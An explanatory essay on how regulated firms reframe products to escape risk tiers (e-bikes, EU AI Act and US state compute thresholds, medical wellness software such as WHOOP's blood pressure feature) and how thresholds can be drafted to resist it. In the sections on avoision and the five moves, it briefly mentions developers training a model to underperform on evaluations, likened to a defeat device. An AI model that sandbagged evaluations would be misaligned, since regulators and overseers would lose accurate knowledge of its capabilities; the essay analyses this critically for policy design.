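# How regulated firms reframe products to escape risk tiers, and how frontier AI thresholds can be written to resist it

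## What risk tiers are and how a firm can move a product between them

A risk tier is a legal class of products, activities or firms with its own set of duties, which are heavier for classes presumed to be riskier. Medical device law, bank regulation and vehicle emissions rules all use tiers. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and several American states have also created tiers for artificial intelligence, with the heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models.

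A firm whose product is near the boundary between two risk tiers has a reason to get it into the lower one. It can make the product less dangerous, which is the purpose of the law. Or it can change the product, its description, its boundaries or its measurement so that the product falls in the lower tier while the risk stays about the same. This second approach is called reclassification gaming. Anyone who drafts a threshold (the numerical or verbal test that decides whether something falls into a higher tier) has to expect it.

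Regulators use risk tiers because strict rules are expensive to comply with. A single rule for all medical devices would either put the makers of tongue depressors out of business or let bad pacemakers through, depending on how strict it was. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, interpret the European Union's AI law in these terms. On their reading, it prohibits systems whose risk is excessive, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk ones and leaves the rest alone because regulating them would cost more than it was worth. They also point out that if duties scale with the assessed risk, providers will want a low assessment, and where the law leaves part of the assessing to providers, they can adjust what they measure until they get one. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking".

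### The parts of a tiered rule

Every tiered rule has five parts: a thing the law regulates, a measured property of that thing, a threshold for that property, someone who classifies the thing, and duties that apply above the threshold.

Suppose a country treats an electric bicycle as an ordinary bicycle if its motor stops pushing at 25 km/h, and as a moped if the motor keeps pushing above that speed. The thing regulated is the bicycle as it leaves the shop, the property is the speed at which the motor cuts out, and the line is 25 km/h. The duties are that moped riders need a number plate, insurance and a helmet, and moped makers need official approval for each design. Each maker tests its own bicycles and prints the result on the frame. This is called self-classification, and many real laws use it, at least at first.

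The rule is meant to prevent injuries in collisions, but it doesn't mention them. It uses cut-out speed as a proxy because an inspector can check a speed. Most gaming exploits the difference between the danger and its proxy.

### Counting the work that goes into a model

The AI laws have the same five parts, but they measure the amount of calculation used to train a model instead of speed. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts through training until the outputs are useful. Each adjustment takes calculation, and the laws count the floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used in training. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The usual word for the total is "compute". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares it to the distance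 a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed.

A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need a little under four months.

In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model acquires general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the model on smaller, more specific data to make it better at particular tasks. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Cumulative training compute is the total compute used across all the stages and earlier models that a given law includes, and the laws differ in how they calculate it.

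The same article lists the practical reasons lawmakers chose compute. Nobody can train a model without it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Because very large amounts cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. But compute tracks capability only loosely, and the article recommends using it as a filter that triggers a closer look, with some mechanism for updating the threshold.

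A frontier model ordinarily means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The American state laws instead define the term by a fixed numerical threshold, so the two meanings diverge as the technology advances. In 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counted only a handful of models above the states' threshold and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be far from the frontier in the ordinary sense. The threshold may also exclude models that pose serious risks. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

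### The lines now in law

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51(2) says a model is presumed to have them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP (2024 text, quoted in Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025), but benchmarks and other technical tools can also show that it does. The class carries extra duties, including notifying the European Commission and meeting cybersecurity requirements. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and general enforcement of the Act began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. A 2026 amending regulation postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses to December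 2027 and August 2028.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The National Law Review gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later.

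New York settled on the same number after changing its test. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act selected developers by how much they had spent on compute. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the deal in which lawmakers replaced that test with one based on revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

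The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), shows all five parts of a tiered rule in a few pages:

- The thing regulated is a foundation model, meaning one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".
- The property is the computing power that went into training it, later modifications included.
- The line is 10²⁶ operations.
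- The developer does the counting, so this is self-classification.
- Above the line, a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Illinois has since copied the design, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027 and to have risk frameworks and outside audits from January 2028.

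No federal statute had displaced these state acts by early December 2026. The federal government had a compute threshold before any of the states did, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order on entering office. Trump's own order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can lead to lawsuits but cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override the states, and drafts that would do so have circulated in both chambers. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a bipartisan House text in June that would suspend state laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington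 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate text in September. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to persist, and see a federal standard as possible under the new Congress. A separate federal scheme for frontier models is voluntary and specifies no compute figure; Crowell & Moring note that the order behind it leaves the figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

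### What a firm can escape

Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues searched the AI Act for openings for avoision, much as security testers probe a computer system for weak points. They listed a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent in some way, and benefits the firm, for example by cutting compliance costs. They sorted the strategies into three levels by how much of the law the firm escapes.

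A firm escapes risk tiers most completely by taking its product outside the law's scope. The AI Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and have some autonomy, so a firm could put a person at the end of an automated process and argue that the person makes the decision with some advice from software. People tend to over-rely on such advice, as Yew and colleagues point out, so the risk may hardly change. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues cite seed producers who altered plants with radiation or mutagenic chemicals and stayed outside EU rules on genetically modified organisms, although the crops had similar qualities.

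A firm that cannot escape the Act's scope may still qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts AI developed for the sole purpose of scientific research, and it waives some duties for open-source models. Yew and colleagues imagine firms that relabel commercial development as research, or that publish a model so expensive to run that hardly anyone can use it. Japan set a precedent for the first tactic when it killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. The open-source waiver does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP may both avoid the systemic-risk duties and remain eligible for the waiver.

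At the remaining level, the firm accepts that the law applies but argues that its product belongs in a lighter category. For example, an AI tutor would fall under the Act's high-risk uses if its maker sold it as a tutor. If the maker instead presents it as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at tutoring, the maker has lighter duties even though the same pupils use it.

Yew and colleagues say that avoision under the AI Act is scarcely documented because the Act is new, and that they hypothesise most of their AI cases from precedents in other fields. They add that the courts have yet to interpret the Act and may close some of the openings. The precedents also vary in strength. Several defendants tried to stretch the exemption for experimental use in US patent law to cover commercial work, and they lost. The paper also compares a model tuned to do badly on evaluations to Volkswagen's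 defeat device, the software that lowered a car's emissions during tests, but the device was illegal, so it fails the paper's own first criterion. The taxonomy seems most useful as a list of places to look for avoision. Industries with decades of tiered regulation are a better guide to how often firms take these routes.

### Five moves

A clause has to target specific actions, so a drafter needs to know how a firm escapes a tier as well as what it escapes by doing so. Most of what firms do falls into five moves. The examples below suppose that the bicycle maker wants to sell a machine that reaches 45 km/h without following the moped rules. The AI versions are possibilities that Yew and colleagues raise.

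1. *Change the product.* The maker fits a limiter that holds the motor to 25 km/h until the owner presses two buttons at once. An AI developer could train a model well above the compute line and use it to produce a smaller one that performs nearly as well, a technique called distillation. Whether the smaller model escapes depends on whether the law counts the compute of the larger.
2. *Change its description.* The maker sells the fast bicycle "for use on private land" and asks no questions. The AI tutor sold as a general-purpose model is the same move. The term for it is strategic scoping: choosing how to describe a product's purpose, users or boundaries with the tier in mind.
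3. *Split it.* The bicycle is slow, and the fast controller comes in a separate box. A video search company could run its AI classifiers outside the EU, merge their labels with a simple rule-based program, and send only the finished label to European users.
4. *Change how it is measured.* The maker tests with a heavy rider and a half-flat battery. An AI developer could choose benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable, or train the model to underperform on them.
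5. *Change who counts as responsible.* The maker leaves the unlocking to the shop, which then becomes, on paper, the manufacturer of a moped. Under the AI Act a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties. It could steer the system with carefully written prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it has modified nothing.

Firms can also make these moves honestly. Some makers will respond to the 25 km/h limit by fitting a motor too weak to push a bicycle any faster. Their bicycles carry the same figure on the frame as the ones with the two-button trick, but the collisions are milder, so the rule has worked even if the maker only wanted to avoid the paperwork. A firm is complying rather than gaming the rule if the risk falls along with the tier. By that standard, a developer does what the European threshold encourages if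 it stops training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ends up with a less capable model, but not if it recovers the missing capability by distilling a larger model.

Ordinary technical progress can also let a capable model fall below a compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP two and a half years later. If the new model fell below the threshold, the public would face the same risk as if the developer had gamed it. An anti-avoidance rule, which lets an authority disregard arrangements made mainly to escape a duty, would not apply because the developer made no such arrangement. Covering the model would require a lower threshold or a test that does not depend on compute.

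## Estimating what a firm gains by staying below a threshold

Before choosing where to put a threshold, a drafter can estimate how much a firm would gain by avoiding it. Moving a product into the lower tier usually means giving something up, and the authority may find out. The firm gains by staying below when

**C > V + p × F**

- *C* is the compliance cost avoided: what the upper tier's duties cost over the product's life, minus what the lower tier's cost. Work the firm would do anyway doesn't count. Profit lost to a delayed launch does.
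- *V* is the value lost by shrinking, redesigning or relabelling. It includes the engineering work and the customers who wanted the original product.
- *p* is the chance that the authority discovers the move and puts the product in the upper tier. It is close to zero for a firm that has really made a smaller product.
- *F* is what the firm pays in that event: the fine, any sales it loses, and the compliance bill C, which it now has to pay after all.

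Leaving C out of F is an easy mistake, and it makes gaming look more profitable than it is. Rearranging the terms gives a break-even chance of detection, (C − V) / F. If the authority catches a smaller share of firms than that, gaming pays. (This assumes a firm that cares only about money and guesses p correctly. Real managers may comply at a loss, or be more frightened of the regulator than they need to be.)

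### Notches and slopes

V is tiny for a firm just over the line and grows with the distance the firm has to come down. C may behave differently. The total cost of compliance jumps at once at a notch, but rises gradually from the line upwards on a slope. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016), the standard review of the subject, calls the start of a slope a "kink".

In the electric bicycle example, suppose each km/h of cut-out speed above 25 adds €40,000 to the profit on a design, and approval as a moped costs a flat €100,000. A 26 km/h design earns an extra €40,000 but costs €100,000 to approve, so the maker slows it to 25. The same goes for every design up to 27.5 km/h. A 30 km/h design earns an extra €200,000, so its maker pays for approval.

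If the flat fee is replaced with a charge of €20,000 for each km/h above 25, the maker of the 30 km/h design still pays €100,000. But no maker gains by lowering its design's speed, because each km/h given up saves €20,000 and loses €40,000. This works only if the charge per km/h is less than the €40,000 lost. At €50,000 per km/h, every maker in the example would reduce its design's speed to 25 km/h.

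### How to measure bunching

Bunching is the excess of firms or products just on the cheaper side of a threshold. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the actual distribution with an estimate of the one that would exist without the threshold, called the counterfactual. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that the assumptions behind a simple comparison of firms on the two sides fail when firms can choose their side.

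The researcher sorts the products into narrow bins, leaves out the bins near the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest and extends it across the gap. The table shows this for electric bicycles in an invented country. Outside the range from 23 to 28 km/h, the number of designs falls by two per bin, so a straight line fits well enough.

| Cut-out speed (km/h) | Designs on sale | Expected without the line | Difference |
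|---|---|---|---|
| over 21 to 22 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| over 22 to 23 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| over 23 to 24 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| over 24 to 25 | 100 | 48 | +52 |
| over 25 to 26 | 6 | 46 | −40 |
| over 26 to 27 | 24 | 44 | −20 |
| over 27 to 28 | 32 | 42 | −10 |
| over 28 to 29 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| over 29 to 30 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

The excess below the line is 10 + 52 = 62 designs. An average bin there would have held 49, so the excess is about 1.3 normal bins. Above the line, 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 designs are missing. Makers may have dropped the other eight or stopped selling them in that country. AI developers can also keep a product out of a market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty.

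*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applies this arithmetic to Colombian public contracts, where the value of a contract limits which purchasing procedures an agency may use. Its bins are one per cent of the threshold wide, and a contract exactly at the limit counts as below it, because the law allows it. Procedures with no value limit provide a good check on the method, since the same calculation should find no bunching among them. At the cutoff for small purchases, the missing contracts above the cutoff did not balance the excess below, even when the search extended 25% past it. Splitting can produce that pattern, because it replaces one large contract with several small ones.

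The estimate depends on the counterfactual, which is the distribution that would exist without the threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which tests whether money launderers keep their transactions under banks' alert thresholds, lists two assumptions used to construct it. Manipulation goes in only one direction and has a limited range, and the distribution would otherwise be smooth across the threshold. Economists have relied on the same assumptions in studying taxes, mortgages and the fuel economy of cars. Where smoothness is doubtful, *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) suggests using an actual distribution for comparison, from before the rule or from a place without it.

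Even a perfect estimate would count the makers who fitted weaker motors together with those who used the two-button trick. Bunching is evidence that firms responded to a threshold, but showing that they gamed the classification also requires measuring the risk, in this case by riding the bicycles.

### Two cases under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's top penalty, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, applies to prohibited practices, though Yew and colleagues name it as the reason firms will keep to the letter of the law. For breaches of a provider's high-risk duties, the Act's *Chapter XII* sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most firms, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this concession to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines as larger firms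 with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Article 80, in the European Commission's published text, provides for fines where a provider misclassified a system as non-high-risk to escape the requirements.

Suppose a company with €2 million in turnover sells software that marks school exams, a high-risk use. It could relabel the product as a study aid and drop the features that only examiners need. It would then save the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, for which Yew and colleagues quote estimates of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% on top of development costs.

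Both figures come from a study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and its partners, and CEPS objects to how others have used them. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the €400,000 probably combines CEPS's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (a firm's documented procedures for controlling design and testing), which is €330,000, with its figure of €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A firm that already has such a system doesn't pay the setup cost. The 17% applies only to firms that meet none of the requirements in their ordinary work.

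Ben Mueller, who wrote the report that CEPS was criticising, defended counting the quality system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports an even higher estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which in 2024 put the cost at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. These are all forecasts, since the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. One of the few actual prices is the €2,390 a day that the certification company BSI charges to assess a quality system, according to its 2025 fee list.

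The frontier developer's case looks very different. While arguing for stricter rules, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance for a 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a €2 billion investment. The estimate covers a draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act, and the €2 billion includes buying the chips outright. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training at that scale costs only about $100 million, but €1.4 million for compliance would still be under 2% of that.

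To allow for the age of these numbers, the table raises the bill to €30 million, roughly twenty times The Future Society's figure. It assumes the model will earn €1 billion in profit, a version small enough to stay below the threshold would earn 5% less, and the company has €30 billion in turnover. For comparison, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August. The fine comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, under which makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

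All the figures are illustrative except the rules for the maximum fine and the €400,000.

| | Small provider, no quality system | Small provider, system already in place | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, cost avoided | €400,000 | €55,000 | €30 million |
| V, value lost | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50 million |
| p, chance of detection | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Maximum fine | €60,000 | €60,000 | €900 million |
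| F, fine plus C | €460,000 | €115,000 | €930 million |
| V + p × F | €96,000 | €61,500 | €68.6 million |
| Firm gains by | staying below | complying | complying |

The fine does little to deter the small provider without a quality system. If detection were certain and the fine were the only consequence, relabelling would cost €110,000 and save €400,000. The prospect of having to comply in the end anyway is a stronger deterrent, but even with that cost included in F, the authority would have to catch 76% of such firms to make relabelling unprofitable. Under Article 99, authorities must consider the losses a firm avoided when they set a fine, but they can't exceed the €60,000 cap. They can also use non-monetary measures, and one that stopped sales would raise F greatly. The other option is to lower C, for instance with simpler paperwork for small firms, which the 2026 amendments also provide.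 The firm in the second column already has a quality system, so its C is low and complying is slightly more profitable than relabelling.

The frontier developer has no reason to stay below the threshold even if nobody checks, because V alone is larger than C. The research group Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, and a €30 million bill is under 1% of that.

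A drafter whose rule could delay a launch would be sensible not to rely too heavily on this result. If the model earns its €1 billion over a single year before rivals overtake it, a six-week delay costs about €115 million. That brings C to €145 million, and the developer gains by staying below the threshold. The answer also changes for a model planned at 2% above the threshold, because trimming it would cost almost nothing, though it would also make the model hardly any safer.

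### Whether developers want to use less compute

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute is a bad basis for a threshold at any level. He notes that American bank rules get stricter as a bank grows, but banks want to grow, which counteracts the incentive to stay under the threshold. Compute is an expense, so developers already want to get the same results with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. One of Ball's examples is an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Cohere's own *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers might game compute thresholds instead of addressing risks.

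In terms of the inequality, Ball is claiming that V can be negative. A bank that stays small turns away business, but a developer that gets below the threshold by finding a cheaper training method saves money. It would do so even if C were zero, so the threshold didn't cause the move. The law changes the decision only for firms that would lose something by going below, but less than they would save.

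The counterargument is that a leading developer that learns to train twice as efficiently will keep its budget and build a better model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and that the leading companies were committing further to scale. For such a company V is large and positive, because a smaller model means losing customers to a rival. Ball partly concedes this, writing that frontier developers "aim to use massive scale" while still having reason to economise.

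Spending since then supports the reply. Compute has become cheaper and total spending has kept climbing, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described in April. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. These totals are indirect evidence about training because they include the cost of running models for customers, which the thresholds ignore. They also come from the leading developers. Ball's argument seems to fit developers with less money who are a year or so behind much better, and the leaders' spending isn't evidence against it for that group.

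### What bunching by AI developers would look like

If Ball is right, models should cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ FLOP in the American states, with few just above. The cluster should include models from companies that could have afforded a larger training run, and these should perform about as well as models above the threshold. If the reply is right, the leading companies will move past each threshold without holding models just below it, and the distribution will show no cluster there.

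The models known so far show no obvious gap just above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above it by mid-2025, and six had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, where bunching below the threshold should have left few models. But this is a weak test, because the EU's duties for such models began only in August 2025 and the estimates are rough. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 1.1 × 10²⁵ could easily have used half that. Errors of this size would spread a real spike across dozens of the one-per-cent-wide bins used in the Colombian study. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it.

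Small numbers of models make the estimate less reliable. Suppose the curve predicts three models in the bin just below the threshold and six turn up. If models arrived independently, chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve. But they aren't independent, because a company's next model depends on its last. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities when they ignored this kind of dependence over time. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) adds that better statistical methods protect a researcher against sparse data but not against a wrong counterfactual.

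Leading developers also don't stay near any threshold for long, because their training runs grow so quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI modelling in which the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A leading developer that trains one model at half the threshold will probably train the next one well above it.

The test will improve as more models arrive. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. This range is very wide, but it provides a baseline from before the duties applied. A count far below 103 would be a reason to look for missing models, though an industry slowdown would produce the same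 shortfall.

A cluster of models just under 10²⁵ FLOP would be stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance if it appeared only after August 2025, if it were absent among models not sold in Europe, and if there were no similar cluster under an arbitrary figure such as 3 × 10²⁵. But with so few developers, internal records may be more informative than statistics. A training plan that stops at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and moves the remaining work to a stage the law doesn't count would be good evidence, even from a single company.

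## When the seller's stated purpose sets the tier: medical software

Medical device law starts from what the maker intends the product to do, whereas a compute threshold is a number, even if outsiders have to estimate it. The same wrist-worn optical sensor can be a fitness gadget or a regulated device, depending on whether the company sells it for pacing a run or for detecting heart disease.

In European law, a product's "intended purpose" is the use its maker states in labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents. The EU AI Act relies on the same idea for its high-risk uses. The American term is "intended use". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, infers it from the maker's statements, but also from the product's design and how the maker distributes it.

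In both places, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves out software for lifestyle and well-being. For software that counts as a device, the Regulation's Rule 11 sets the class. As adopted in 2017, it works like this:

| What the maker intends the software to do | Class |
|---|---|
| Inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
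| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitor processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Makers can certify most class I software themselves, but an independent body has to assess software in class IIa and above. This difference gives makers a reason to argue that their software informs no medical decision.

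American device makers must register, follow labelling and reporting rules and run a quality management system. Many must also notify the FDA before they start selling. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly all AI devices reached the US market through this notification route, known as 510(k). The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route doesn't require prospective testing on people, so it can be less demanding than it sounds. For a firm new to the field, much of the cost comes from the quality system and the delay. CEPS's top estimate of €330,000 under the AI Act gives a rough idea of the scale.

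### A blood pressure reading sold as wellness

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device requirements for low-risk wellness products, whether hardware or software.

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a wristband that tracks heart rate, sleep and recovery from exercise. The FDA treated the band as a wellness product until May 2025, when WHOOP added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop rolled out a tool that measures blood pressure* (2025). WHOOP says the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then shows systolic and diastolic readings each morning, estimated from heart rate and blood flow during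 sleep. WHOOP presented the feature as a way to see how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and performance.

FDA officials met the company twice that month and told it the feature was a device. WHOOP disagreed in writing and kept selling. On 14 July the agency sent it a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). Its main argument was that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that provides one is intended for diagnosis even if its maker never mentions disease. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels didn't mention hypertension.

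The FDA also cited the green, yellow and orange gauge on which WHOOP's app showed the reading, and the website's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights". It wrote that WHOOP's disclaimers couldn't outweigh what the product did by design, and that some people were using it to monitor their hypertension. The agency also argued that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, which often has no symptoms, and so delay treatment that would prevent a stroke or heart attack.

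WHOOP rejected all this publicly the next day and in a formal response on 4 August, relying on the Cures Act exclusion. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, it also cited in-app disclaimers telling members not to use the readings for medical decisions. The formal response quoted Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, on clearing away regulatory barriers. A law professor told The Boston Globe that the company was taking "a real calculated gamble". Earlier firms in this position had yielded. The genetic testing company 23andMe did so after a warning letter in 2013. Owlet, which sold a sock that measured babies' blood oxygen, received its letter in 2021 and later obtained authorisation, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* recounts.

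The FDA told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function". Six months later, on 6 January 2026, it issued a revised wellness policy, *General Wellness* (2026), without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. One of the policy's new examples could describe WHOOP's band: a wrist-worn product that reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. The FDA now classes such a product as low-risk wellness if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use.

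WHOOP also changed the product, though it is hard to say how much. Later that month, the medical technology consultant Blythe Karow compared WHOOP's pages with the new policy in *WHOOP, There It Is* (2026). Karow found that the company had dropped the words "medical" and "clinical grade" but didn't seem to have changed the interface or marketing otherwise. The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026, citing the updated policy and changes to both the product and its labelling, which it did not list (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2026). WHOOP may therefore have changed more between January and June. The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", but it did not concede that the feature had never been a device.

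### Who was right about WHOOP

Three lawyers, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), make the best case for WHOOP in *Blood Pressure Rising*, written days after the warning letter. They argue that device status had long depended on the maker's claims, and that "inherent association" would cover much of what the FDA had left alone. Blood oxygen is as closely tied to disease as blood pressure is, yet the agency has separate product codes for oximeters sold for sport or wellness, while the same oximeter sold to a hospital needs clearance. Karow makes the same point about bathroom scales, since weight is just as "inherently" associated with obesity. On this view, the FDA overreached in July and corrected itself in January.

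The FDA's defenders can answer that American law never rested on claims alone, and that WHOOP contradicted itself. It told the agency that its blood pressure feature wasn't medical, but put the feature in its most expensive subscription, next to its FDA-cleared heart features. Karow, who thought the agency's legal theory was a stretch, also criticized the company for this. The case closed only after WHOOP had modified the product.

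Politics may explain some of the reversal. Kennedy had said he wanted every American to have a wearable within four years, and the FDA's commissioner presented the new policy as part of cutting unnecessary regulation. Karow had predicted that lobbying Kennedy would fail, but wrote in January that she had been wrong.

It remains unclear whether people are safer. The danger the FDA described depends on how accurate the readings are and how much people with hypertension trust them. Dropping "medical-grade" may lead some users to trust them less. The validation condition could also help, but FDA staff said at a later town hall held by the agency that the policy sets no specific validation requirements, and WHOOP had announced its own validation before the policy existed. Selling the feature as wellness was strategic scoping from the start. Whether it was reclassification gaming depends on how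 many people use the readings medically, and the FDA published no figures on that.

At the same town hall, FDA staff gave a clearer example of a tier that depends on wording. A resting heart rate of 100 beats a minute is an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness band may alert its wearer at that rate and suggest seeing a doctor, as long as the alert omits the number and the condition's name. Law firms have developed a routine for handling such distinctions. *FDA's 2026 General Wellness Policy and What It Means for Manufacturers* (National Law Review, 2026) advises makers to document the wellness purpose, review every screen and advertisement together, and repeat the review before each update.

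In the earlier inequality, V was small for WHOOP because a company loses little by deleting a phrase. *p* depends on both detection and enforcement, and the FDA knew about the feature within weeks but never enforced the upper tier's duties. WHOOP's chief executive wrote in June that many experts had advised removing the feature as the only way forward, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. Other companies that get the same advice may now give it less weight.

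### Putting a doctor after the software

The Cures Act also excludes some software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support. The FDA explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January. The software must meet four conditions, here in the wording of the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) but shortened:

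1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records and published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

If the same program gives the same advice directly to a patient, it meets the definition of a device. So a company can change the legal class of its software by putting a professional between it and the patient. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* describes the same boundary inside a hospital, where an AI agent that drafts text for a doctor to sign is "assistive documentation", but looks like a medical device once it proposes orders the hospital's computers can execute.

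The EU is stricter here. Rule 11 covers software that supplies information for medical decisions, no matter who makes them, so the software isn't exempt just because a doctor makes the decision.

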